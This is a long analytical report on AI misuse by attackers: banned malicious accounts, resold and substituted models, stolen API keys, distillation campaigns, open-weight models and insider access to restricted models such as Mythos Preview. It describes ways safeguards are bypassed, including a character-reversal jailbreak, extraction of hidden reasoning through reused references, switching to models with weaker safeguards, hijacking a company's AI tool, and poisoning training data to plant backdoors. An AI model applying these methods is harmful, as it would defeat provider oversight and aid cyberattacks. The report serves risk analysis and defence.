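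The choice of product seems to depend more on the task than on who the attacker is. The published cases do not show that more organised attackers favour the API, though this would be plausible given their programmers and larger scale. Two state-linked espionage groups used Claude Code. Mali's intelligence service got much of a national surveillance system, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, from what was probably one consultant with one Claude subscription. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone and used the API, as did a French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen API keys for a month, targeted 42 political organisations, media outlets and related bodies in Europe, and got into at least 14.

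Guru and colleagues provide the only large comparison. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. People who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable scores.

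This is useful evidence, but the score does not measure how organised an attacker is. Since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, at most about 166 used only chat or the API. A comparison with so few accounts could miss a difference that affects only a few very capable groups.

Claude Code also makes the comparison less clear, because it runs on both monthly subscriptions and API accounts. The 80% figure does not show how many of these attackers used a consumer plan.

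The tasks attackers gave the model were a better guide to risk. Only 54 of the 832 used the model for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated, because it counts harm and an attacker already inside a network is closer to causing it.

### Why use a monitored service?

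Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can study what an attacker did and close the account. Attackers can avoid both by running an open-weight model on private hardware, but many use the monitored services anyway, probably because the models are better and the accounts cost little. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but the effort suggests that some criminals highly value a stronger model.

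An attacker who steals an API key gets free computing, and the attack looks like the work of the key's owner. The hacktivist's software switched between several stolen keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

Attackers can also spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate used a competitor's more permissive model for the requests that Claude would refuse.

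A ban may therefore be only a minor setback. Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, and its operator was back within days. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers linked to China try to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them, to keep a supply of replacements. The operator in Bangladesh averaged only three or four runs of the script on each of 29 accounts, if the total was close to Anthropic's minimum.

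Some of the results also remain in use after an account is banned. Mali's surveillance system runs on local servers with a local model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from getting help from Claude but did not shut down the system. A weapons group in Yemen had already built a flight simulator that worked without Claude when Anthropic banned the group.

An attacker who is investigated can lose more than an account. Anthropic published web addresses and other technical traces from many of its cases, which let defenders block the same equipment elsewhere. It also gave Apple and Google details about the dating apps, and removal from the app stores would hurt that business more than losing access to Claude. Investigators can sometimes identify people too. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but named their institutions in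 conversations with Claude.

A ban also has to come in time. Suppose a provider takes D hours on average to ban a malicious account, and the ban is equally likely to come at any moment. An attack that needs H hours then finishes before the ban with probability:

e^(−H/D)

If bans took a hypothetical one day on average, an attack lasting three hours would succeed 88% of the time, and one lasting 34 hours would succeed 24% of the time. These lengths match the two fast ShinyHunters operations. To cut the shorter attack's success rate to 50%, the provider would need to ban accounts in about 4.3 hours on average, and even that assumes the attacker has no spare account. Classifiers that block requests as they arrive avoid this delay.

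### Attackers missing from the reports

A threat report can include only people whom someone noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the sources of its cases as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The radio station case began with a tip from outside investigators, and the Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic explains how it found most of its influence cases, but for hacking it often says only that it detected the activity, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of hacking its tools tend to miss.

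When detection rates differ between products, ban counts can hide a large difference in misuse. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 attackers use the chat app and 500 use the API. The provider catches 5% of the chat attackers and 20% of the API attackers, perhaps because automated requests are easier to spot. It bans 100 people on each product, so misuse looks equally common on both, although four times as many attackers use chat. Ban counts could also understate API misuse, since a reseller's single account can hide many customers.

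Published cases are unusual even among banned accounts. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. In most of the hacking operations it chose, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. Of the 832 accounts Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to spread through a network. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in misuse, because the September report covers a later period, but choosing the most striking cases would produce the same pattern.

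The 832 accounts are also a selected sample, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. They found that the share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. More attackers asked for help with live operations in the second half, which suggests that part of the rise is real.

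Neither study reports how many accounts were active or how many the company banned in total, so readers can't work out how common misuse is. If 80% of malicious accounts used Claude Code, that could mean Claude Code attracts attackers, or that most people who do technical work with Claude use it.

### Doubts about the providers' accounts

Outside researchers have questioned how much of the work AI did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic found that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic holds the conversation records, so outsiders cannot calculate the percentage. It is also unclear what counts as a step. A model might run hundreds of routine commands while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether the attack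 works.

Anthropic's later report gives outsiders more to check. Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian group used, and journalists had reported in 2023 on a surveillance company whose product closely resembled one that Anthropic found someone building with Claude. These accounts make it more likely that the operations were real, but they do not confirm how much Claude contributed.

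Google had the code for a criminal group's exploit of a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, but not the AI conversations that might have produced it. It concluded with high confidence that the group had used AI, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It thought the model was probably not Gemini. The script's features are reasonable evidence that AI helped write it, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw.

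There is also disagreement about how much AI has changed the attackers themselves. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic's September report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, but the details support a weaker claim. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and they directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The group included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. Their case shows that AI can greatly help people with some training, but not that training no longer matters.

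Google made stronger claims in November 2026. The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompts to teams of autonomous AI agents. Google said in a statement about the report that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", according to Mancini's *Google* (2026), a news story for The Hill. The statement describes systems that study software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack without human involvement. But at the threat level Google says attackers have reached, the attack as a whole still involves at least one human operator.

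Google used the same announcement to promote its own AI security products, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, was more measured, saying that the attacks exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale but do not rely on groundbreaking methods. Anthropic also attributes the change mainly to cheaper labour, although the hacktivist it describes did use a previously undocumented flaw.

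Providers could answer some of these doubts by reviewing a defined group of accounts and reporting everything they find, including the harmless activity. Anthropic did a limited version of this in biology. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

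## Evidence on unofficial access and substitutes

People who cannot use a provider's tiers, or do not want to use them under their own names, have four main alternatives. They can buy access from a reseller, steal someone else's, train a copy on the model's answers, or download a rival model with open weights.

| Route | Typical user in published cases | Price to the user | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
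| Resale | Researchers in countries the provider does not serve | From below the official price to about seven times it | An audit of 24 resold models |
| Theft | Criminals, hacktivists, resellers | The effort of finding a key, while its owner pays for the usage | Case reports from providers |
| Distillation | Competing AI companies | Hundreds or thousands of accounts and up to millions of requests | Accusations by US companies, which China's government rejects |
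| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | A free download, plus computing | Benchmark scores |

### Resale

The best study of resale is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to a well-known model through their own accounts, get around the provider's regional limits and do not disclose how they reach the model. It excludes companies such as OpenRouter, which also pass requests to other providers but are open about it.

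They looked for these services in 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers.

The buyers mostly seem to have wanted the ordinary product. Official access can be expensive, hard to pay for from abroad or unavailable in the buyer's country. Most of the papers came from places such as China, where some US companies do not sell their models. The study started its search from academic papers, which will miss criminals, so it cannot show what share of resellers' customers are attackers.

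Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 in all. They fingerprinted each one by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 cases (45.83%), the answers were closer to those of a different model than to those of the one advertised. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually far from its own.

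The method is fairly accurate. In tests on models whose identity the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of services using the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Correcting for those errors would put the true substitution rate among the 24 services at about 47%. The small number of services is a bigger problem, because the rate among the other 14 may be higher or lower.

One service charged the official price for GPT-5 and apparently supplied GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the answers pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. One of these services charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and seems to have delivered Gemini 2.5 Flash.

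Even the right model can perform worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money. This would probably hinder an attacker who needs a model to plan a long intrusion more than one who wants a phishing email.

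Fraud of this kind is more of a nuisance than a barrier for a determined buyer. Ten of the 24 models passed the fingerprint check without any warning sign, so a buyer choosing at random would need 2.4 tries on average to find one. Some websites now test resold models for substitution. Price did not predict accuracy in the audit, so paying more is not a reliable way to avoid the problem, although 24 models are too few to rule out a connection. Four of the 17 sellers had also closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

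Resold models did not consistently have weaker safeguards either. Against a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. On a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one of the resellers than through official access, but the difference was only 0.04 versus 0.02. An attacker who practises on a resold model may therefore learn a technique that doesn't work on the official one.

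The audit ran from September to December 2025, before Fable and Mythos existed. If a reseller does pass requests to the real Fable, Anthropic's classifiers still screen them. But the buyer is harder for Anthropic to identify, because someone else holds the account, supplied the payment details and passed any identity check.

But the reseller can read everything the buyer sends. Anthropic reports that resellers often save their customers' conversations, so a criminal who uses one to avoid Anthropic's records may leave a more complete record with the reseller. It also reports that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company to collect conversations with US models.

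### Stolen keys and hijacked tools

Case reports are fairly reliable on how thieves find and use keys, but not on how common the thefts are. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys left there by developers. A second system collected access tokens from GitHub. According to Anthropic, most of the confirmed breaches linked to this person used logins from these two systems. The search covered all kinds of credentials, so AI keys could turn up as a by-product of ordinary hacking.

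In several intrusions, the group took a victim's AI keys from the victim's software vendors. It used one of these keys for about three weeks, at the key owner's expense, to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

The bill might not have revealed the theft. An attacker who sent 10 million tokens a day to Fable 5.2 and received 1 million back would add $120 a day to the bill at November's prices, or $2,520 over three weeks, which a company with hundreds of developers could easily overlook. Under the seven-day limit on keys in Defense Access, a stolen key would work for three and a half days on average if thefts were spread evenly over the week. The thief would then have to break in again or find another key.

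Identity checks do little against this kind of theft, because the key's owner has already passed them. Banning the account stops the attack but also cuts off the victim. A stolen key also comes with its owner's safeguards and permissions, so a key from an approved penetration-testing firm would be much more useful to an exploit writer than one from a shop's customer service bot. The closest published example is the Mythos Preview case, in which outsiders gained access with a contractor's credentials.

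Attackers can also take over an AI system that the victim already runs. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported on in November, the hackers prepared for months, including by using sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools.

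The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026) that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI made the theft possible, but it shows a gap in threat models that cover only which AI models an attacker can get. A company's internal assistant may be able to read documents or operate systems that an outsider cannot reach, and a hijacker's requests may look like an employee's. An attacker who hijacks such an assistant has no reason to apply for a vetted tier or jailbreak a public one.

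### Distillation

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that secretly collect a rival's answers on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

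The later figures are much larger. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had passed 151 million. The table gives the September figures for the five companies with published totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where published |
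|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

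The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. One campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

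In September 2026, OpenAI described another campaign. It noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

That is four prompts per user over two days, which looks like very light ordinary use. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have cut that traffic by almost 90%, but it would not have affected the users OpenAI found or Xiaomi's accounts, which averaged about 13 a day. Providers therefore have to look for similar requests across many accounts. Resellers make this harder by mixing distillation with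 other customers' traffic, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The campaigns often targeted the model's step-by-step reasoning, which can teach a student model more than a final answer does. Providers usually hide this reasoning. Claude returns a reference to it so that the API can look it up when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. The operators in OpenAI's case did much the same with encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the encryption or gain access to stored conversations.

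OpenAI has since fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation before that reasoning. The motives include security as well as competition. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* singles out exact reasoning traces as important to protect for cyber safety.

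### What the accused companies answer

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September 2026, after a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The claim about distillation is true but does not address the fake accounts.

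In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who attributed Anthropic's accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

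Anthropic has published more about how it made its attributions than OpenAI has. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public product plans. Outsiders can judge this method but can't check the underlying records. OpenAI published no technical evidence when it attributed a "core cluster" of its case to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but did not report a reply.

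Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to portray their rivals' progress as copying. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. This doesn't make the reported number of accounts wrong, but that number is little help in estimating how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

### Why a competitor behaves differently from a criminal

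A competitor collecting answers for training needs millions of good ones, mostly on harmless subjects such as coding and data analysis, so classifiers that look for exploits or ransomware will let most of this traffic through. The competitor can also keep using the answers long after a ban, whereas a criminal needs a useful answer about a particular target before the provider closes the account.

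Companies also tend to have larger budgets than criminals. At a hypothetical five cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million. Few criminals could spend that on a copy they would still have to train, but it is a modest sum for a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. Such a company can also continue after losing accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

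The subjects were harmless except in Zhipu's case. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model solved the exercises, while Opus mainly graded the answers. This is the clearest published case of a public model's safeguards keeping out a skilled organisation, and of that organisation finding what it wanted elsewhere.

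Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The vetting probably helps, since nobody can open thousands of Mythos accounts with disposable email addresses. But a competitor that mainly wants better general reasoning also has little reason to try, because Fable has nearly the same ability outside the restricted subjects.

If a competitor releases a distilled model with open weights, anyone, including criminals, could use what it learned without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking cyber questions on the public tier does not fully stop cyber ability from spreading. Anthropic describes this research only briefly, so the size of the effect is unclear.

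Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the forwarded requests contained working passwords for a government database. People who choose a Chinese service to keep their requests from a US company may therefore not succeed.

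### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Downloading an open-weight model requires no reseller, stolen key or false identity. The main drawback for an attacker is that the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot released the model on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to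 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for other users. This would also fit Anthropic's claim that general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects.

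The loss may matter more in a long attack than one would expect from the scores. Suppose an attack has several steps, each as hard as a test task, and the model has to get every step right on the first try.

| Version | One step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 61% | 37% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| Its predecessor | 33% | 0.4% | Near 0 |

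Over ten steps, the removal cuts the chance of success by two thirds. Real attackers can narrow the difference by retrying a failed step or doing it themselves. They can also train the released weights on hacking material. That takes more work than removing refusals, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, but a criminal group with a good programmer might manage it. Only one group would have to do so and share the result.

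### What the routes do to entry cost

Resale and theft make accounts easier to replace, so a ban deters attackers less. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that succeeds on 9% of accounts before the provider closes them, an attacker with 50 accounts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At a hypothetical $10 each, the accounts would cost $500. This calculation assumes that the provider treats every account separately, but Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity when it suspects resale. These measures could make later accounts much less useful than the first.

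Neither route removes the safeguards on a public model. Both mainly reduce the money and identification an attacker needs and the risk of detection, while a jailbreak still takes about as much skill. Open weights eliminate the risk of detection by the provider and let the attacker remove the safeguards, but the attacker has to find hardware and accept a weaker model. A skilled attacker with little money would probably prefer a stolen key, while a state agency with its own data centre might prefer open weights for work it wants to keep secret.

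The routes are also connected, because thieves supply keys to resellers, resellers sell conversations to AI companies, and the companies may release the weights of models trained on those conversations. Protecting ordinary business keys better could therefore slow distillation as well as hacking. But a successful crackdown on resellers might raise the price of stolen keys and encourage more theft.

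### Benchmark lag and attack lag

Even if an open-weight model reaches a closed model's score six months later, attacks of the kind the closed model made possible could arrive before or after that point.

Attacks using an open model could come later because a test covers only part of an attack, and a model that can find flaws may not be able to carry out an intrusion, as Commey points out. Attackers also need time to set the model up and learn what it does well. Defenders may use the months before the open model arrives to fix the flaws that a model of that ability can find, which would remove the easiest targets.

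Attacks could arrive earlier because many do not need the best model. The hackers in Anthropic's September report managed with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. There is no lag for work that open models can already do, and an attacker with a stolen key for a closed model does not have to wait for an open one.

The usual comparison also sets an open model against a closed one with its safeguards off, which few attackers can access. An exploit writer using Fable who cannot get past the classifiers has only Opus 4.8, which has an 8.8% success rate on Firefox exploits. An open-weight model that scored 30% on the same test would be far behind Mythos but would still give that attacker more than three times the public tier's success rate.

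## Case reports of insiders, contractors and vendors

An exploit writer who finds the public and open-weight models too weak could look for someone who has access to a stronger one, such as an employee of an approved partner, the developer or one of the developer's contractors. Few such cases are public, and most of those that reached court concern stolen documents rather than access to a model.

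### Four kinds of insider

The table shows what four kinds of insider could typically do. Actual permissions vary from job to job.

| Insider | Use | Lend | Copy | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved partner's employee | A model with some safeguards removed | A login or key | The model's answers | Nothing in the model itself |
| Vendor's contractor | Whatever the contract requires, sometimes an unreleased model | A login | Answers, test material, the developer's instructions | Training data or test results, if the job involves them |
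| Developer's ordinary employee | Internal models, often before release | A login, though usually tied to a company device | Code, designs, research | Code, if a reviewer approves it |
| Employee with access to weights or safeguards | A model with no safeguards | A login or a private copy | The weights | The weights, the training process or the classifiers |

A partner's employee, such as a security engineer at a bank, could run an attack or let someone else log in. The engineer could not take the weights, because the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Money is probably the most likely motive, since a criminal gang might pay well for a working login. The developer can check its own logs, but it relies on the partner for controls such as background checks.

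A vendor's contractor tests models, prepares training data or does other outsourced work, and may see a model before any partner does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that outside testers had about three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. A developer knows less about a contractor's staff than about its own, and may be slow to learn that a contractor's employee has left. Contractor staff may misuse their access out of curiosity alone. The most useful controls are probably a separate environment containing only what the job requires, and access that expires when the job ends.

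A developer's ordinary employees can often use a model weeks before anyone outside the company. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. An employee might misuse this access to take material for a new job or their own company, or because of a grudge. Role-based permissions limit what each person can open, and logs make anyone who copies material more likely to be caught.

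An employee with access to the weights or safeguards could do permanent damage, since the developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Delaney and colleagues identify three insider risks: misuse of a model, theft and malicious modification. The motives they describe include personal grievances, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state.

Malicious modification may be the hardest of these to detect. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Nobody can read all the training data closely. Training a large model twice on the same data produces different weights, so a company cannot check a suspect model by retraining it and comparing the weights. Even if the company found a backdoor, it might struggle to prove that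 an employee was responsible, because the poisoned documents could have come from a scraped website. Requiring a second person to approve each change would help if that person could recognise a harmful one.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they belonged to a Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models.

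One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with this person's credentials. The group also had to work out where Anthropic hosted the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group made an informed guess, using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The leak from this supplier may therefore have made the contractor's login more useful.

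Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

The evidence for some parts of this account is much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos Preview in April | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
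| It gained access on 7 April | One unnamed person, and possibly the documents Bloomberg saw |
| It did not use the model for cybersecurity | One unnamed person |
| It came in through a vendor | Press reports, and Anthropic's confirmation that it was investigating this |
| Nothing outside the vendor's environment was affected | Anthropic's early statement that it had no evidence of this |

The claim of harmless use is the least certain. A demonstration can show that people have access, but not what they did with it on other days. The unnamed person feared reprisal, and anyone close to the group would have had a reason to call its motives innocent. Anthropic could check the claim against usage logs if the vendor's environment kept them.

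It has apparently not published the results of any such check. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the investigation was still open and the vendor's identity unclear. There is still no public account of how many requests the group made, when its access ended, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. If the dates are right, the group had the model for at least 14 days. One of the ShinyHunters breaches took about three hours, so a criminal with the same access would have had plenty of time.

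David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A leak becomes more likely as more people have access. If each of 5,000 people had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance per year of passing that access on, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 39%, compared with 5% for 500 people.

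But the person in this case reportedly worked for a contractor, not for one of the partners Lindner was describing, so the case is better evidence about Anthropic's suppliers than about Project Glasswing's members. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could get the model, China must already have had it. A state agency is certainly more capable than a group of enthusiasts, but nobody has published evidence that one used this route.

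The group apparently needed only one member with the right job and some knowledge of Anthropic's usual practices to gain access. Published accounts mention no bribe, forged documents or new software flaw. Anthropic's checks on its partners would have done little to stop the group, because nobody in it had to apply for access.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta had a similar problem with its LLaMA model in 2023, but could not reverse it. On 24 February, it announced that researchers at universities, public bodies and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and it decided on applications case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

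Meta sent takedown requests for some copies but had no way to recall the rest. It has never publicly identified the person responsible, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

Meta's vetting kept unapproved users out for only one week. Each approved researcher received a complete copy of the model, so Meta depended on every recipient's discretion and computer security. Anthropic, by contrast, could cut off the forum's access to Mythos Preview.

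The LLaMA leak provides little evidence about harm, because the model was weak by current standards and people mostly used it for research and hobby projects. A leak of Mythos-class weights would reach a similar audience, though fewer people would have the hardware to run them.

### What the courts have established

The best-documented insider in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors showed he had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023.

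The files Ding took described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. He did not take model weights. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding was uploading additional files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as his company's chief executive. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after they began. Video footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while he was abroad, which made it look as though he was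 at work.

Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files shortly before leaving in January 2016. Waymo, which took over the project, said in its civil complaint that it became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email. The email contained a drawing of a circuit board for Levandowski's new company, and the board resembled Waymo's. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

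xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential material about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that it discovered this when it reviewed its security logs. These are one side's allegations in a civil case, unlike the findings against Ding.

All three engineers had legitimate access to at least some of what they were accused of taking, and all three were leaving or preparing to leave for another company. These cases support the idea that a developer's ordinary employees are most dangerous around a job change. But employers have more reason to examine the files of someone joining a competitor, so they are more likely to catch such people.

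None of the three was accused of using a restricted model to attack anyone or of selling access to one. Well-established law covers trade secret theft, and downloading a file leaves clear evidence. But if an employee asks an internal model for an exploit on a friend's behalf, the only evidence may be a conversation that looks like ordinary work.

### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level is defined by the most capable attacker its protections should usually stop.

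| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
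| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders appear at SL3 because their existing access can make up for a lack of money and staff. But an insider who works for an intelligence service also has that service's resources and belongs at SL4 or SL5. A company at SL3 could therefore stop an angry employee acting alone but remain exposed to the same employee with a foreign government's help.

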